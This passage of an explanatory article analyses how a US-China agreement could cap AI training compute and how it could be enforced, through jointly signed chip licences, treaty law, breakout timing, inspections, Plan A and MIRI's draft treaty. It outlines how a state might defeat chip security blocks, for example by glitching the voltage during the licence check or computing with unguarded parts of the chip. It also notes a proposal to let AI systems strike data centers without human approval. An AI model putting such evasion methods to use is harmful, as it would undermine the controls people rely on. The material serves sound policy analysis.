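Because A has the chips, it can try to run them without a licence. It might alter the circuits, disturb the voltage during the licence check, or compute using only parts of the chip that no security block controls. Petrie proposes putting thousands of these blocks on each chip, so that A would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie mainly considers a secret private project with about $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and a state would be harder to stop.

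*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that states can probably break the best protective enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate. At $10,000 a chip, unlocking 5,000 chips for a secret run would cost $50 million, which a large state could easily afford. At $1 million a chip, it would cost $5 billion, and buying other chips on the black market would be cheaper.

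### What exists today

The cryptography for dividing a key works, and organisations already use it, as the cryptographers' election shows. No AI chip on sale is known to require jointly signed licences, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a basic version of this licensing could reach existing chips through a firmware update within a year. The more secure version, with thousands of blocks, would require new chips and is still a design.

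A and B could build a weaker version now from ordinary parts. They could set the facility's scheduling software to start a large job only after it receives both parties' signatures, and guards from both sides could watch the computer that runs the software. A could still bypass the software by expelling B's guards, but B would know immediately.

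## What could make the agreement binding without a single enforcer?

If A expelled B's guards, B would know immediately that A had broken the agreement, but it would have no enforcer to turn to. If A and B were companies, they could go to court, and the court could seize the loser's assets. A court can hear a dispute between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and no international police force would retake the building. A treaty legally obliges A to keep its promises, but whether it does depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose. The parties therefore have to think about incentives as well as legal wording.

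### What the law allows

The main rules on broken treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). China joined in 1997. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run of 10^26 operations would probably qualify, but giving B 39% of the machine time for a month instead of 40% probably would not.

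If one member of a treaty with many members violates it, the others can act together against the violator. A single member can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty.

Except in cases of special urgency, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must give the other parties at least three months to object. In that time, A could finish the 29-day run three times. Under Article 60, the parties can write a faster procedure into their agreement.

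The law also leaves each state to judge the facts for itself unless the parties agree to let someone else decide. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty had banned, and Russia denied it. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019, citing a material breach, and left it six months later. No court ruled on the accusation, and Russia kept the missile.

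### When does cheating pay?

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, without any outside authority to punish a breach. The covert-adversary model described earlier took the cost of being caught as given. Between states, much of that cost is the future cooperation that the cheater loses. If A is certain to be caught, keeping the agreement pays when

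gain from cheating before others can respond < yearly value of cooperation × years it would have continued.

Suppose the agreement is worth $1 billion a year to A, compared with having no agreement, and A expects it to last another 15 years. Ignoring interest, A would lose $15 billion by wrecking it, so building a secret model worth $5 billion would not be worthwhile. If A had only a one-in-three chance of being caught, its expected loss would fall to $5 billion and it would no longer have an incentive to comply.

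An average life of 15 years corresponds to a 6.7% chance of collapse each year, or 50% over ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a similar estimate for the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades. If A came to expect a 50% chance of collapse every year, the average remaining life would be two years and A would have $2 billion to lose. An agreement is therefore more likely to fail if both sides expect it to.

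The two sides may also value cooperation differently. War on the Rocks points out that a country with a large lead might have no reason to accept monitoring if it thought the lead could become permanent. The trailing country would welcome the same monitoring. The leading country would need some other benefit to accept it, such as access to the shared facility or protection from an accident in a rival's laboratory.

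### Breakout arithmetic

B can make cheating much less attractive by stopping it before A gains anything. For that, B needs

detection delay + decision time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose A secretly puts all 100,000 chips on a forbidden run, which would take 29 days. B's monitors raise an alarm after three days, and B takes a week to investigate and decide. B then stops signing the chips' licences, and the last of them expire a week later. The run stops on day 17, 12 days before it would have finished. The table shows what happens if one condition changes.

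| Situation | Breakout time | Detection | Decision and response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 chips | 29 days | 3 days | 14 days | Stopped with 12 days to spare |
| An inspector visits once a quarter instead | 29 days | Up to 91 days | 14 days | Up to 76 days too late |
| A needs a third as much computation | 9.6 days | 3 days | 14 days | 7 days too late |
| A diverts only 5,000 chips | 579 days | 180 days | 14 days | Stopped with 385 days to spare |

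The third situation could arise within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. On the same chips, A could then reach in under ten days the capability that takes 10^26 operations today. To keep up, the parties would have to lower the limit, speed up their response or reduce the number of chips.

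The same arithmetic limits the size of the site. If B needs 17 days to stop a run, A could finish first with more than about 170,000 of these chips. In practice B would have some extra time, because A would still have to test the finished model and put it to use. But B could not stop the run by announcing sanctions on day ten, because a response that doesn't physically interrupt the work can only punish A afterward.

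### Suspending cooperation and restricting trade

The simplest response to a breach is reciprocity. If A exceeds the training limit, B stops following it too. This deters A if A fears B's unrestricted training more than it values its own. The threat is weak if A has more chips and expects to win the race that follows.

Ending the whole agreement after every failed check would be a mistake, because with the 11 false alarms a year calculated earlier, it would last about a month on average. B could instead suspend part of the agreement, for example by withholding A's access to the pooled records until A explained a discrepancy. A partial suspension would hurt B less than ending the agreement, so A is more likely to believe B would carry it out.

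Long notice periods can slow a withdrawal. MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A departing state would also have to hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable before leaving. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that this goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They also recognise, in discussing North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a state leaving to train a forbidden model would have every reason to ignore this requirement.

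Pressure from outside the AI agreement can give countries another reason to keep it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Trade restrictions are one possible form of outside pressure, and a country could also use them to punish a later breach.

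Restrictions on chip sales would work slowly against an existing facility. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year, A would lose only about 900 of its 100,000 chips in two years if nobody sold it replacements. Broader restrictions could hurt sooner, but they would hurt both sides. China leads the United States in producing goods such as rare earths, batteries and industrial robots, so it could retaliate. Other suppliers would also have to join in, or A could buy elsewhere. Trade restrictions therefore seem better suited to bringing a country into an agreement, or keeping it there over several years, than to stopping a run that takes a month.

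### Plan A

AI Futures published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation for avoiding a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries would slow AI research, make it public, let other companies and countries catch up, and ensure that they could reverse the growth in computing power if the deal failed.

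Plan A has no global regulator. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could see what it allowed because training methods and the activity of research clusters would be public. Kokotajlo describes a website that would show the clusters' logs in real time. With only monthly audits, a company could start a forbidden project as soon as the auditors left.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them to sites the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

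If the agreement broke down openly, AI would advance much faster than in a secret project, because the declared sites would have about 66 times as many chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better AI systems. On that estimate, the declared chips could do the secret project's ten years of work in roughly six months. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the co-author also considers a breakdown the greater risk and puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal at about 20%.

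If the agreement broke down, the plan would rely on the mutually assured compute destruction described earlier. A side that destroyed or disabled the other's new chips would probably lose its own. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", sized to reflect the balance of power before the deal, so both could return to roughly where they started.

The choice of site depends on who would fight over the data centers. The co-author argues that if American data centers were far from China, the United States might successfully defend them, or China might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. If they were in Mongolia, the United States could not expect to hold them. Its staff would probably wreck the chips as they left to keep China from getting them, so nobody would have to bomb an American city.

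Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so expensive that nobody would order it over a tariff, but still preferable to letting a rival become all-powerful. The plan would therefore do little about smaller violations, which governments would handle with protests, tariffs and bargaining. The AI Futures authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

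### Would anyone destroy the chips?

Forethought, a research organisation, objects that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back improvements in software. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). These figures are rough, and some experiments have to run one after another however many chips are available. But even a much smaller increase in speed would make the 17-day response in the worked example too slow.

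The rival would have to detect the breach, decide to act and destroy the chips within that time. Meanwhile the violator could copy its new model's weights to another site and send troops to defend the data center. It might also have secretly disabled the mechanism that lets the rival stop the chips.

Forethought worries most about the decision to retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. If the United States broke Plan A and China refrained for the same reason, the American violation would succeed. To retaliate, China would have to accept a certain economic disaster to prevent an uncertain one. Its computing power would also fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because the stocks in cold storage would reflect the American lead before the deal. China would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centers,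 since the violator could use them to rebuild. By then, those might be most of the physical economy on both sides.

One remedy Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval. This would prevent human hesitation from delaying a strike, but a false alarm would then cause a catastrophe that nobody could call off. Forethought's main alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then broke down, each side would need time to build more chips before it could race at full speed.

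Kokotajlo accepts much of this criticism and told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan. But he still prefers more chips and slower software progress, because governments can destroy a chip but cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computation. He argues that if other countries declined to destroy the chips, they would presumably have judged the danger fairly low, and the world would at least have had several years to prepare.

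That last argument is weaker than the others. A government might hold back because its hospitals and banks needed the data centers, even if it thought the danger was high. Forethought's proposal doesn't rely on that choice, but secret projects could benefit more from leaked software than from advances that require huge clusters. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. It recommends starting without the extra chips because governments could add them later but would find it very hard to give them up.

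The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that Plan A explains how two countries could cripple each other's economies but not how they would settle a disagreement before doing so. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban a training method. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and still considered their loose arrangement safer than none. The critic answered that governments might refuse to sign something so loose, and added that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but no comparably clear signal would show that an AI project had become dangerous.

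Critics also argue that no instrument can verify how leaders will behave. A meter can record an unusual load, but a person has to decide whether to treat it as a fault, and that person may be a minister whose career depends on the agreement. Kokotajlo says bad decisions by regulators are his team's top concern. He proposes letting rival companies, scientists and other governments examine the same information, so that regulators would hear from people with opposing interests. He thinks anyone who finds the remaining risk unacceptable should support stopping the development of superintelligence. Public scrutiny would make a bad decision harder to hide, but it could not force a leader to reverse it.

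### A coalition led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty would stop dangerous AI development indefinitely, possibly for decades. It relies on a coalition because a pause by fewer countries might not last. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

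The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council. A technical body would track chips, collect declarations and propose changes to the rules, but either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits for 30 days without asking the council. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and larger runs would be illegal.

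The council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a country give up hardware, or calling for sanctions. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions". If a country had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. It would have to try milder measures first if there was time, publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and avoid unnecessary harm to civilians. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

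This might work against a small country that refused to join, but it is less clear how it would work against the two leading members, China and the United States. The council needs consensus for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block one on its own territory. The council would probably also need consensus to declare a violation. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each reach its own conclusions. But if they disagreed, each could rely only on its own threats, much as it would without a council.

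MIRI's precedents for military action include the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States or China seems unlikely to treat an attack on its own data centers as legitimate just because it had signed a clause allowing one. MIRI's researchers argue that states might take such action anyway, and that stating the rules openly makes the threat clearer and easier to limit.

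### Who decides that someone cheated?

Arms-control agreements have usually combined joint institutions with each side's own judgment. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty, and how much opportunity for spying, a government would accept, rather than the result of a technical calculation.

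Suppose scientists examined the seismic records each year and were left with ten suspicious tremors, one of which was a secret nuclear test. Three random inspections would have a 30% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 70% chance. If better instruments reduced the suspicious tremors to four, three inspections would have a 75% chance. The parties to a compute agreement could similarly resolve part of a dispute over inspections by improving the evidence used to choose inspection sites.

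MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. At that rate, visiting the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified would take nearly seven years.

The Soviet Union later accepted far more inspections than it had refused in 1963. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a factory in Magna, Utah, while American inspectors monitored one in Votkinsk. The START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The technology had improved since 1963, but the larger change was probably political, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the agreements.

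The two countries could also raise suspicions privately in joint commissions, but these did not always produce quick answers. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not permit one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The delay was tolerable because the radar was never finished and could not have transformed the military balance in a month, but six years would be too long under a compute agreement with a 29-day breakout time.

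Argentina and Brazil created a more equal system in 1991. Both had developed uranium enrichment secretly, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s. Their joint agency, ABACC, sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. If one side seriously violates the agreement, the other can suspend or end it after notifying the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions.

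ABACC shows that neighbours can inspect each other without a superior authority. Its history includes a dispute over secrets like the one A and B would face. In 2004 Brazil screened its centrifuges from inspectors to protect the design, and eventually agreed on a way for them to check the uranium without seeing the whole machine. But Argentina and Brazil were becoming friendlier when they created the agency, and neither was close to gaining the kind of advantage the United States and China hope to get from AI.

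For the example facility, A and B could set up a commission with equal numbers from each side. The hard part is deciding what happens when the vote is tied. If an inspection needs a majority, A can always block it. If an inspection goes ahead unless a majority votes against it, a tie lets it proceed. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes blocking even harder, since three-quarters of its executive council must vote to stop a challenge inspection. Even a strong right to inspect may go unused, though. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

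The commission would also need deadlines. In the draft treaty, a country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours, while inspectors watch the perimeter and may search anyone leaving. Even if the council decided immediately, inspectors might not enter until the sixth day. That would fit within the 29 days at the example facility, but the facility could reach the draft's own limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours, so the draft depends heavily on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites.

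A and B could set a different response for each stage. An unexplained gap of 1,000 chip-hours might lead to a request for records, and refusing that request might lead to an inspection. If inspectors found an undeclared run, B could stop signing licences without waiting for the commission to agree. War on the Rocks recommends defining a significant breach and its consequences in advance. This would leave less to argue about during a crisis, although A could still dispute whether the facts met the definition.

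Other countries would be more likely to join B in imposing sanctions if they could check the evidence themselves. Signed commitments would help, because B could publish proof, without revealing the log's contents, that A's log did not match its earlier hash. Evidence from a spy or a secret sensor would be harder to share, because B might have to expose its source to persuade its allies.

### Better monitoring exposes more secrets

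In August 2026 War on the Rocks published an argument that better verification can make an agreement less attractive. The article's example is a US-China agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical secretariat monitor them. The agreement would provide warning but need not limit how capable the models became. To check a declaration, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how heavily each side used them. The same information could show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power in a war.

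Even a narrow report may reveal a lot when combined with other information. Suppose B learns only how many chip-hours A leaves idle each day. A sudden drop every four months might reveal when A starts training a new model. B could compare those dates with A's hiring, power use and scientific papers, and reanalyze old reports when it had better software. The AI that helps B find violations would also help it infer information that A never agreed to disclose.

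If the parties restrict the reports to protect secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home can use that doubt to demand more inspections, which would expose more secrets. In the formula for a self-enforcing agreement, closer monitoring therefore reduces what A can gain before B responds, but may also reduce what the agreement is worth to A.

War on the Rocks proposes that the inspected country should be able to check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The one-way links and limited outputs described earlier have the same purpose. No one yet knows whether they would work against a determined state, and they could not stop B from drawing conclusions from the permitted reports. A would have to decide whether the extra warning was worth that exposure.

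### If there is no treaty

Washington and Beijing may not sign a binding AI treaty any time soon, as Trager and McGuire's doubts suggest. MIRI's researchers also acknowledge that there is no political will for their proposal. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a treaty. Even a ratified treaty might not last. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

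Governments sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. These steps didn't have to wait for ratification, but they gave neither side a right to inspect the other's withdrawals.

Kokotajlo now leans towards a similar sequence for AI. The United States would regulate its own companies first and seek a deal with China if China raced ahead. He thinks an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn so much from American ones. China would not be obliged to reciprocate, but the United States could begin without settling who would inspect whom.

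Informal restraint can end without warning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961 after preparing in secret. A and B could start with matching public promises, but they would need a written arrangement before B's inspectors could enter A's facility or B's signature could control A's chips.
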